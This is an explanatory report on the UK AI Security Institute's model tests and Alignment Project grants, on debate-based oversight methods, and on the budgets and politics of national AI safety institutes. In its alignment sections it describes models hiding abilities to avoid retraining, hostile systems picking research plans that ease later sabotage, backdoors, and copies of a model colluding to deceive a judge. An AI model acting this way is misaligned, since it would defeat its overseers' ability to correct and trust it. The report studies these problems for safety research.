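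A model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a success. A model that would succeed 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of failing 30 attempts in a row. A criminal who could try 20 times with that model would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. This is one reason the institute does not certify models as safe. Irving said that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks.

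In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. Models completed 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. These results on the institute's own tasks are good evidence that models have improved quickly, but they aren't enough to predict how many more attacks will succeed, because that also depends on attackers' skills and victims' defences.

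The institute therefore also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of its simulations is a 32-step attack on a network, in which the model has to choose its own route and use what it learns along the way. This is much harder than a set of separate tasks, since one mistake can end the attempt. A modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. For illustration, if each step depended on the one before, a model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish all 32 only about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%.

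In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 was also among the strongest models the institute had tested on its separate cyber tasks. At about the same time, the institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months, and that the doubling time had shortened. It warned that this estimate relied on a narrow set of tasks.

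### Have companies or ministers acted on the results?

There is little evidence on whether the institute's tests have changed what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned the tests in the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shows that the tests took place but not that either company changed its model because of them. The institute often does not disclose its results, or whether a company acted on them, for reasons of security and commercial confidentiality. In its review of 2025, the institute reported that safeguards were improving. Its tests may have contributed to that, but companies also have their own safety teams and reasons to avoid embarrassment.

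The institute can't compel AI companies to cooperate, and Irving acknowledged that it wants to preserve its relationships with them, which is hard to avoid when cooperation is voluntary. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. These rules could have given the institute a right to information, but by January 2025 the government had not brought them to Parliament.

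Ministers have listened to the institute. Governments negotiated an international text on capabilities that models should not have without suitable safeguards. It named help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, both of which the institute tests for. The institute then began working with other countries on specific thresholds. In November 2026 Andy Burnham cited its warning about human oversight and gave the institute a part in publishing new international standards.

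Personal connections make it hard to isolate the effect of the test results. In May 2026 Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. If Starmer took a warning seriously, he may have been responding to the test results or to the judgement of an adviser who would have given the same warning without them.

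## What do the UK institute's grants fund, and whose research questions are they?

Besides testing models itself, the AI Security Institute pays outside researchers through three grant schemes. The oldest mainly funds research on how AI affects workplaces, public services and infrastructure. The largest funds research on problems from the alignment literature, many of which the institute's own staff had written about.

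| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total budget | At most £4 million | No figure on the grants page | Over £15 million, later over £27 million |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Main subjects | Society and infrastructure | Misuse, safeguards and other security problems | Alignment and control |
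| Applications | Over 300 | No figure on the grants page | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | No list on the grants page | 60 |

### Grants on society and infrastructure

The institute announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants, part of its work on societal resilience, at the AI summit in Seoul. It left much of the selection to UK Research and Innovation, which also funded Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed these, and the institute made the final choice.

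All 20 projects include a British organisation, and many concern a single industry or public service. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. A team at the Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-generated disinformation could turn a security incident into public disorder. Researchers could have proposed any of these projects without ever reading the AI safety community's work.

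A few projects are closer to that community's interests. Three are about how AI agents compete or cooperate. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on hard choices. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music usually stays torn if the law firm adds £100 to the salary. If the two careers were exactly equal, the extra £100 would make law the better choice. An AI system that gives every option a score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

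The institute expected these projects to produce insights within 12 months. Its grants page describes them as under way and reports no findings.

The Challenge Fund is closer to the AI Security Institute's testing work. It invites universities and non-profits anywhere in the world to study subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The institute tells applicants it could use their research when it tests models and advises ministers.

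### Who wrote the Alignment Project's questions

The origins of the Alignment Project's questions are much clearer than those of the institute's first research programme. In May 2025, less than three months before the project launched, the institute's alignment team published a research agenda on the Alignment Forum. Benjamin Hilton, Jacob Pfau, Marie Davidsen Buhl and Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote the agenda (Hilton 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team*).

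Their plan starts from safety cases, which the institute also wants AI companies to write. The team takes a proposal for aligning AI, writes down everything that would have to be true for it to work, and looks for the gaps. For debate, the method that Irving is best known for, the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* gives four claims that a developer would have to defend:

- Training has taught the AI systems to play the debate game well.
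- A system that plays the game well gives correct answers.
- The system behaves in much the same way once people use it.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The team expected many of the gaps to be ordinary problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. It wanted to find specialists who weren't working on alignment and pay them to solve these problems. The team thought that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing questions.

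The Alignment Project carries out this plan. Its agenda sorts the questions by discipline, so an economist or a psychologist can go straight to the relevant part. *Cognitive Science* covers the mistakes people make when they judge an AI system's work, for instance because they have limited attention. *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers incentives for AI agents that act strategically. *Learning Theory* covers why a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere, and *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* includes models that hide their abilities during training to avoid being changed. The agenda also includes questions about control.

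The origin of the questions is clearest in the part on complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* contains nine groups of problems, and in six of them the institute cites papers that Irving co-wrote. In two others, it cites Paul Christiano, who had advised the government's taskforce in 2023. In the ninth, it invites entirely new approaches and recommends work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the developers of infra-Bayesianism. Some questions are repeated almost word for word from the May agenda. For example, according to both documents, one of Irving's debate methods requires an AI system to estimate probabilities accurately, and both include the question "Can we reduce this accuracy requirement?"

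Pfau and Irving contributed a problem they call exploitable search. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a research plan and a thousand plans would be equally good. A hostile system could choose the one that makes later sabotage easiest, and nobody could fault the plan. One possible remedy is to try to make the choice close to random by accepting only a plan whose text produces a particular code when a computer scrambles it. But if one text in 1,000 produces that code, the system can reword the plan that helps it most about 1,000 times until a version is accepted. The institute therefore wants a method that restricts the substance of the plan and not just its wording.

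Christiano and colleagues also asked when someone can defend against a backdoor in a model without relearning the model's whole task. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, and it may be impossible to find the trigger by testing. The institute also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser on backdoors. She shared the 2012 Turing Award, came to the question from academic computer science, and now advises the Alignment Project.

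The agenda therefore clearly draws on the safety community's work, but that community had itself borrowed from complexity theory. Computer scientists were studying arguments between two competing provers by 1981, long before anyone applied the idea to AI safety.

When the UK AI Security Institute posted the call on LessWrong, it said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". The institute also acknowledges in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that many of the alignment questions concern debate and scalable oversight because its teams and collaborators had worked on those topics. The two statements are compatible, since few people in the community were working on the complexity theory of debate, and one of them was the institute's chief scientist. Applicants could also propose other ideas, and the institute pointed them to lists of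 problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

### How a weak judge can settle a debate

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person judges which one won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, even when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

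In an invented example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of eight invoices. The judge only has time to read one invoice and do a few sums. The invoices are for £120, £80, £200, £50, £90, £160, £40 and £110, so the true total is £850, but Alice claims £950.

- Alice has to split her total into two halves. She says that the first four invoices come to £450 and the last four to £500. The judge checks that these add up to £950.
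- Bob knows that the last four come to only £400, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it into £250 and £250.
- Bob challenges the last two invoices, which really come to £150. Alice says that they are for £40 and £210.
- Bob challenges the £210. The judge reads the invoice, sees £110 and declares Bob the winner.

At each step, Alice's new figures have to add up to the previous false figure, so at least one of the new figures must also be false. Bob can therefore trace the lie to a single invoice. If Alice had told the truth, every figure that Bob challenged would have turned out to be right, and he would have lost. The judge does three sums and reads one invoice. With about a million invoices, the judge would do only 20 sums and still read one invoice.

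*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. One AI system writes a large change to a piece of software and another reviews it for mistakes. The reviewer claims that a certain function gives the wrong result, the author defends it step by step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

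### The complexity argument

Complexity theory gives a measure of how much a judge gains from a debate. Suppose the judge can only do calculations that finish in a reasonable time. If one AI system offers a proof and nobody replies, the judge can confirm only answers that have a reasonably short proof. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE and believe it is far larger than the class of problems whose answers have reasonably short proofs.

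A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win within 20 moves, ten by each side, with 30 legal moves at every turn. There are 30²⁰ games, or about 350,000 trillion trillion, so nobody can check them all. In a debate, the system that says yes plays the first player's moves, and its opponent replies. The judge looks only at the position after 20 moves. If the first player can force a win, an ideal debater will reach one whatever the opponent does, and if not, an ideal opponent will prevent it.

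The result still holds when some steps are human judgements that no computer can analyse. This matters for AI safety because much of what people want from AI can't be written as a calculation. Complexity theorists say such a result "relativizes", and staff at the institute have argued that a result of this kind is irrelevant to AI safety unless it does.

The argument assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems don't, and this leads to the best-known objection to debate.

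### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the argument about the invoices because he could tell which half of Alice's total was wrong. But a dishonest debater can arrange an argument so that nobody can tell which part is wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would take longer than anyone could wait. Bob has about one chance in 1,000 of challenging the right range, and even if he does, Alice can divide that range again.

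Bob could show the judge the quick test in this case, but few subjects have one. If Alice presents a long argument that a new drug is safe, Bob may have good reason to think the argument is flawed but no way to find the mistake. The judge can't assume that Alice is lying, because Bob would also be unable to find a mistake in a correct argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one solution, called doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to write out her whole argument first, in steps that a person could check, instead of breaking her claim into smaller ones as she goes along. Bob then points to a step that is wrong. This lets an honest debater win without unlimited computing power. But a programmer would have to explain in advance how every part of the code works and answer every plausible criticism, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

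### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' next version, Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

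In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which fits with exactly one being false. Alice then has to show that one of his figures is unreasonable, but she can't, because she can't find the factor either.

The method has a cost, because Alice would also lose if the number really were prime. All of Bob's figures would then be too low, but only by 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for Alice to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Two arguments show the difference:

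- **Unstable:** The conclusion needs all 1,000 claims to be true. If each has a 0.1% chance of being false, one false claim is expected on average, and that can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.
- **Stable:** The conclusion fails only if at least 50 of 100 separate tests are misleading. If each has a 0.1% chance of being misleading, the expected number is 0.1. The chance of reaching 50 is then at most 0.1 / 50, or 0.2%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

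Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can beat any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation, whether or not the argument is stable. When only unstable arguments are available, the judge rejects true claims along with false ones. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it could make the method useless in subjects where every good argument is a long chain.

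Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, computer scientists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The error came from the definition of stability, which used each claim's probability given the others instead of its probability by itself. They corrected the theorem and became co-authors. The institute had asked in its call whether the definition was the right one, so this was the kind of specialist help it wanted.

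The institute's agenda lists several remaining problems. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the known way to construct one could take an impractically long time. The theorems describe how the best players would behave, but training may not produce such players. For instance, a debater might deliberately avoid its best arguments so that training never reinforces them. The experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite show some benefits from debate, but mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, on standard sets of questions.

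People also make predictable mistakes as judges, and a debater could learn to steer every argument towards those mistakes. When the team published its agenda in May 2025, one reader expected debate to fail and thought this problem could grow to include all of alignment. The team replied that one could assume people are wrong about a small, unknown share of questions. The debate would then have to reveal whether errors of that size could reverse the answer. If they could, the system would report that it was uncertain. The same reader thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving even if debate failed. If that is right, the institute's focus on debate is less risky than it looks.

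### Checking an AI system when no debater is honest

All these versions need at least one debater to argue for the truth. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same misaligned model, they may prefer to deceive the judge together. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) look for a method that doesn't need an honest debater. They thank the Alignment Project for its support, so the paper is one of the scheme's first published results. But the National Science Foundation also supported the work, and ARIA partly supported one of the four authors.

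Guan and colleagues question a single AI model in a way that prevents it from adjusting one answer to fit another. The person checking the model saves a copy of its state and asks a question, then restores the saved copy, which has no memory of that question, and asks something else.

The method works for calculations that can tolerate some errors. Suppose a calculation uses millions of small judgements, and its result would stay the same if up to 30% of them changed. If the model reports a wrong result, it must have misreported more than 30% of the judgements. A checker who picks 76 of them at random would miss every false report only about once in 600 billion attempts (0.7⁷⁶). The team's reply about human error relies on the same condition, because a result that tolerates changes to any 30% of the judgements also tolerates judges' mistakes up to that level.

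Guan and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. A simple program guessed the digit from six pixels at a time, and the calculation took a majority vote over up to 67 million of these guesses. In the largest test, the checker examined about 80 guesses and took an eighth of the time needed to count all the votes. The model being checked needed about 59 times as much computation as the vote alone would have required.

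The authors acknowledge that this shows little. The checker could have estimated a majority by sampling about 80 guesses without any help from the model. They expect the method to be useful for more complicated calculations, which they haven't tried. They also didn't count the resources needed to save and restore a model, and the guarantee fails if the model can store information for itself somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

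Yael Tauman Kalai and Ron Rothblum had worked on proof systems for years before this paper. Like many of the National Science Foundation's grantees, they continued what they were already good at. But they also took a question about AI from the debate literature and adopted the institute's requirement that results hold for human judgements as well as calculations, so they did more than describe old work in a funder's terms.

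Other researchers are finding limits to such methods. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result to some forms of debate in which one debater has to convince the judge without revealing the evidence behind her claim. A company might want to do this to protect trade secrets.

### Other projects

The institute chose three projects to show the range of the 60 winners, according to its announcement of the awards.

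LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having aims of its own. In training data taken from the web, the sentence "this herb cures migraines" appears in the same form as a fact from a medical textbook. As part of the project, LawZero wants to record where each statement came from and how trustworthy the source is, so that the model learns "a blogger wrote that this herb cures migraines". This could also make the model less likely to pick up bad behaviour from people whose writing it is trained on.

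Scientist AI will also have one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two parts will communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero will train the checker to have as little agency as possible. The AI Security Institute says this reduces the risk of deception and hidden agendas. That depends on whether the parts' messages reflect how they reach their conclusions.

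The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and information affect what AI systems do. Economists have long asked how to write a contract when an employee knows more than the employer, but they have had to take the employee's memory as given. The designer of an AI system can decide what the system remembers. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to know when forgetting makes a system easier to control. Guan and colleagues' rewinding is one way forgetting might do this.

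Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. Training a model is like letting a ball roll through hilly country until it settles in a valley. Many valleys are equally low, and nobody can predict which one the ball will end up in. One may correspond to a well-behaved model and another to a model that only appears to behave well. In the method that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, the ball keeps moving without losing energy, and the chance of finding it in any given place follows a known formula. The team will test whether the method works for larger models and whether it can steer training towards valleys that correspond to well-behaved models.

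The economists and the Stanford team are the kind of outsiders the institute had hoped to attract. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports winners in eight countries, while the applicants came from 42.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) is another early paper from the scheme. Midtraining is extra training between a model's initial general training and its final preparation for users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken an interest in using it to make models behave better. Coefficient Giving, the community's largest funder, also helped pay for the paper, so it and the British government sometimes support the same research.

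### Who pays

The Alignment Project's backers fall into three groups.

| Type | Backers |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | The UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian and Australian institutes, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |

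Coefficient Giving provided a quarter of the money for the National Science Foundation's programme, but the UK institute raised a larger sum without its support.

The institute has not published what each backer gave, but OpenAI's £5.6 million made up almost half of the £12 million that the project gained between its launch and February 2026. Amazon and Anthropic offered computing resources, and private investors can put money into grantees that want to sell their work.

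In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questioned how seriously the companies took the project, since £27 million is tiny beside what the industry spends on building AI. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and its grant was less than 0.001% of that. But the sums are large for the researchers. The total is more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on similar work in 2024, by Transformer's estimate.

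### Who advises and who selects

The project's seven expert advisers, who include Bengio, come from several backgrounds. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research and belongs to the AI safety community. Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are theoretical computer scientists, and Marcelo Mattar studies psychology and neuroscience. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch.

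It isn't clear how much power the project's advisory board has. In its press release, the government described the project as "led by" the board, but on the project's website the AI Security Institute says only that the advisers guide its direction and research focus.

Reviewers score each proposal on whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and on whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants get four weeks of help from staff who do not sit on the panel that makes the final assessment. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may also "review and score applications according to their own criteria".

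The timetable allowed one week between the application deadline of 10 September 2025 and the shortlist. If the institute kept to it, reviewers had to assess more than 100 applications a day. People who judge that quickly tend to rely on what they recognise, which would favour applicants who wrote about problems from the agenda in its terms.

### Does company money create a conflict of interest?

OpenAI and Anthropic build the systems that this research is supposed to make safe, and both would benefit more from methods they could use than from a finding that no known method works. Funders may score applications by their own criteria, so a company could act on such a preference, and the published rules do not require the institute to reveal the scores.

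OpenAI says it had no influence on selection, and the timing of its grant makes this more believable. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* appeared in February 2026, months after the deadline for applications, and describes the grant, which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer, as paying for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. Anthropic and Amazon can't make the same argument, because they had backed the project from the start. The public has no way to check whether they used their right to score applications.

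The companies probably had little effect on the research questions. The alignment team had published its main ideas in May 2025, before the project existed, and Irving had been working on debate for seven years. But the institute and the industry overlap. Irving developed debate at OpenAI, two of his co-authors on the later versions work at Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who helped to propose it, now runs Anthropic. If the agenda suits the companies, that may be because the same people shaped both.

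OpenAI also said that companies should do the work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers should concentrate on concepts and theory. This division makes some sense, since theoretical work can be done without a data centre, but it would leave the companies as the main source of evidence about whether their own newest models are aligned. Free computing power from Anthropic only partly solves this problem, because researchers who rely on it may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

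Bengio's position is a more direct conflict than any of these. He advises the Alignment Project, the institute cites his work in the agenda, and his own organisation, LawZero, won a grant. He had also become scientific director of Safeguarded AI, whose parent agency, ARIA, is one of the project's backers. Under the published rules, a panel and the funders score the applications, so he may have had no part in choosing LawZero. Few people are expert in both alignment and deep learning, and a scheme that excluded everyone with such ties would lose some of its best advisers or applicants. The institute could clarify whether he was involved by stating who stepped aside from which decisions.

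### Results so far and the next round

The institute announced the awards in February 2026, about three months later than planned, so most projects have had less than a year and it is too early to judge them. The grants have begun to produce research, including the papers on rewinding and midtraining, but neither paper is evidence that anyone can align a system more capable than its overseers. The institute has so far described the aims of LawZero, the economists and the Stanford team, but no findings from them.

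When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it also promised that applications for another round would open that summer. Its *Our priority research areas* also said that applications should reopen in summer 2026. By August, however, *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

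The institute didn't give a reason. Since February, the government had abolished the department that ran the application process, and Irving had left the institute by late July, when a new version of the prover-estimator paper listed him at an organisation called Resolution. Either change could have delayed a second round. So could a shortage of money, since the institute called the £27 million "available" in February, but the August page describes all of it as already awarded. If all of it went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, and any new round will need new funders or more money from the existing ones.

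## What do national safety institutes spend, and who decides what they study?

Most national safety institutes are small offices inside larger public bodies. The American institute has had up to $10 million a year since 2024, although most leading AI companies are American. In that time it has changed its name twice and its leaders several times.

### Comparing the budgets

| Institute | Start | Money announced | Approximate dollars a year | Staff | Pays for outside research? |
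|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2023 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Unconfirmed | As a partner in AI Forge |
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £66 million a year | $85 million | More than 100 technical staff | Yes |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Unconfirmed | Yes, through the research organisation CIFAR |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
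| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50 million for its host centre, set up in 2022 | No annual figure | Unconfirmed | Yes, through its host centre |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million in total | No annual figure | Unconfirmed | Yes, as a backer of the Alignment Project |
| France | January 2025 | No separate budget confirmed | Unconfirmed | Draws on existing agencies | Unconfirmed |
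| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set it up | No annual figure | About 140 planned at launch | Yes, by contract |

The Canadian, Singaporean, Australian and European sums date from when each government set up its institute or host centre, and later budgets may differ.

These sums cover different periods. Canada's C$50 million (about $36 million) comes to about $7 million a year if spread evenly over five years, which is less than the American maximum, even though the total is more than three times the American budget. The EU's €46.5 million was a starting sum, like the £100 million that Britain gave its taskforce in 2023, and it doesn't show what the office costs to run.

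The institutes also do different jobs. The EU AI Office enforces a law, so many of its staff do work that a regulator would do elsewhere. France's institute coordinates agencies that already had their own budgets, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, so its cost is spread across several accounts. Singapore's S$50 million paid for a university research centre two years before that centre became a safety institute.

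### The House Science Committee's letter

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST calibrates instruments and publishes voluntary guidelines, and industry generally trusts it because it doesn't regulate. President Biden's executive order on AI gave the agency new tasks, including work on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

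Within weeks, in mid-December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about the institute's planned research grants. They criticised the agency for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition, according to VentureBeat, which drew on a report by Politico. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

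A grant without a competition gives officials much more power over an agenda than NSF's open calls do. If NIST had chosen RAND privately, researchers with other ideas about AI safety would have had no chance to propose them. The letter is evidence of a poor procedure, but it doesn't show that RAND influenced the institute's research questions.

### The first $10 million

The institute opened without its own funding. In January 2024, senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, two from each party, asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). Congress agreed within about two months, and the four senators welcomed the result in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024).

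The law allowed NIST to spend "up to" $10 million on the institute, as Senate Democrats noted in their announcement, but did not require it to spend the full amount. Congress also cut NIST's total budget by more than 10% that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) argued that the cut had hampered the agency's AI work and added to its backlog of building repairs. The group lobbies for more spending on NIST, so it had a reason to stress the damage, but the size of the cut isn't in dispute.

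### Paul Christiano and the objections inside NIST

On the day in March 2024 that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced the money, VentureBeat cited two anonymous sources in reporting that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who was then also advising the British taskforce. One source said that managers had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling the staff. The appointment was said to come directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

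The staff reportedly feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also had a professional reason to worry. NIST's scientists usually measure things that already exist. They can test how often a face recognition system confuses two people, for example, then repeat the test and calculate its error. The new institute had to judge whether a future model might help someone cause a disaster that had never happened, and it had no agreed unit or reference sample.

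Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, sympathised with both sides. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons that the executive order required, but he also understood why scientists who did "highly grounded" measurement would be uneasy about tests for hypothetical risks. He thought the Commerce Department should make sure that appointments fit NIST's methods, and that it would be a shame if the agency lost its best scientists over one person.

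Raimondo appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety in April. He had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He had also started the evaluation project that became METR. Ars Technica looked for public statements by NIST staff considering leaving and found none. The Commerce Department doesn't comment on staffing, so some people may have left quietly, but nobody has confirmed a resignation over his appointment.

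Christiano's appointment is the clearest link between the AI safety community and the American institute. It gave a member of that community authority over how the government tested AI models. But the executive order had already required the institute to study weapons, and defence officials wanted that work too. Christiano's influence is easier to see in tests of what AI agents can do by themselves, a type of test his organisation had pioneered. When the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Claude later in 2024, they included software tasks that might speed up AI research.

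### Who lobbied for the money

The institute's supporters wrote to Congress repeatedly, and the results varied.

| Date | Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Four senators | $10 million for the institute | Up to $10 million |
| April 2024 | More than 80 organisations | $48 million for NIST's AI work | Congress extended the previous year's arrangements |
| October 2024 | More than 60 organisations | A law to make the institute permanent | No law that year |
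| May 2025 | 24 organisations | $47.7 million in extra money for NIST's AI work | At least $55 million for AI work, of which up to $10 million for the institute |
| April 2026 | 26 organisations | More than the previous year's sums | The institute's allocation was still $10 million in November |

Members of the AI safety community took part in the campaign from the start. The Center for AI Safety was one of five organisers of the April 2024 letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, FAR AI and the Future of Life Institute also signed, as did Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Mastercard, the National Retail Federation and the American Civil Liberties Union. Few of these organisations agree on the main dangers of AI, but they could all support better measurement.

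The letter's requests for technical standards, test methods and objective evaluation were broad enough to suit both a bank that wants reliable software and a researcher who worries about losing control of AI, so they gave the institute little guidance on what to study. The lobbying therefore helped to sustain the institute more than it shaped the agenda.

In October 2024 a trade association and a non-profit led the attempt to make the institute permanent. In a letter, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) warned that without American leadership, other countries would "write the rules for this powerful technology". SIIA, a software trade association that signed the letter, pointed to House and Senate bills that had support from both parties, but neither became law. So the institute continued to depend on the annual budget and on the goodwill of whoever ran the Commerce Department.

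For 2025, Congress extended the previous year's funding. When the Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) letter was sent that May, NIST hadn't yet published a budget request for the following year. The signatories, who included the AI company Anthropic, asked Congress to meet the request the agency had made in March 2024. President Trump's outline budget had one line about NIST and did not mention its AI work.

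Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $1.16 billion. The explanatory statement to the law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, told the agency to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement. The safety institute could get "up to" $10 million of this, with no minimum.

NIST's research account rose by $392 million, to about $1.25 billion, but money for its own laboratories fell by about 1.6%, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show that $405.3 million of the new total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, and many of those projects were outside the agency.

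It is hard to say how much the lobbyists achieved. They mostly asked Congress to give NIST what NIST had asked for, and senators from both parties already supported the institute. The statement also describes the $55 million as money for "ongoing" work, so some of it probably paid for research that NIST would have done anyway. The maximum for the institute itself has not changed since the senators' first letter.

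### From "safety" to "standards"

Layoffs could have closed the institute in early 2025. The Trump administration was preparing to dismiss federal employees who were still on probation, because they are easier to remove than permanent staff. Fortune (2025) reported in February that most of the institute's staff were on probation. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, had already left that month.

The institute survived, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's announcement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be the AI industry's main point of contact in government, and would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure.

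Britain changed the name of its institute in the same year, from "Safety" to "Security", but kept loss of control and alignment in its remit. The American change went further. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre:

- Help the American economy adopt AI.
- Shape the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI.
- Track competition with China.
- Support the secure use of American AI.
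- Protect American AI from adversaries.

The first two areas concern sales and adoption, which industry ministries usually handle. None of the five mentions AI systems that escape human control.

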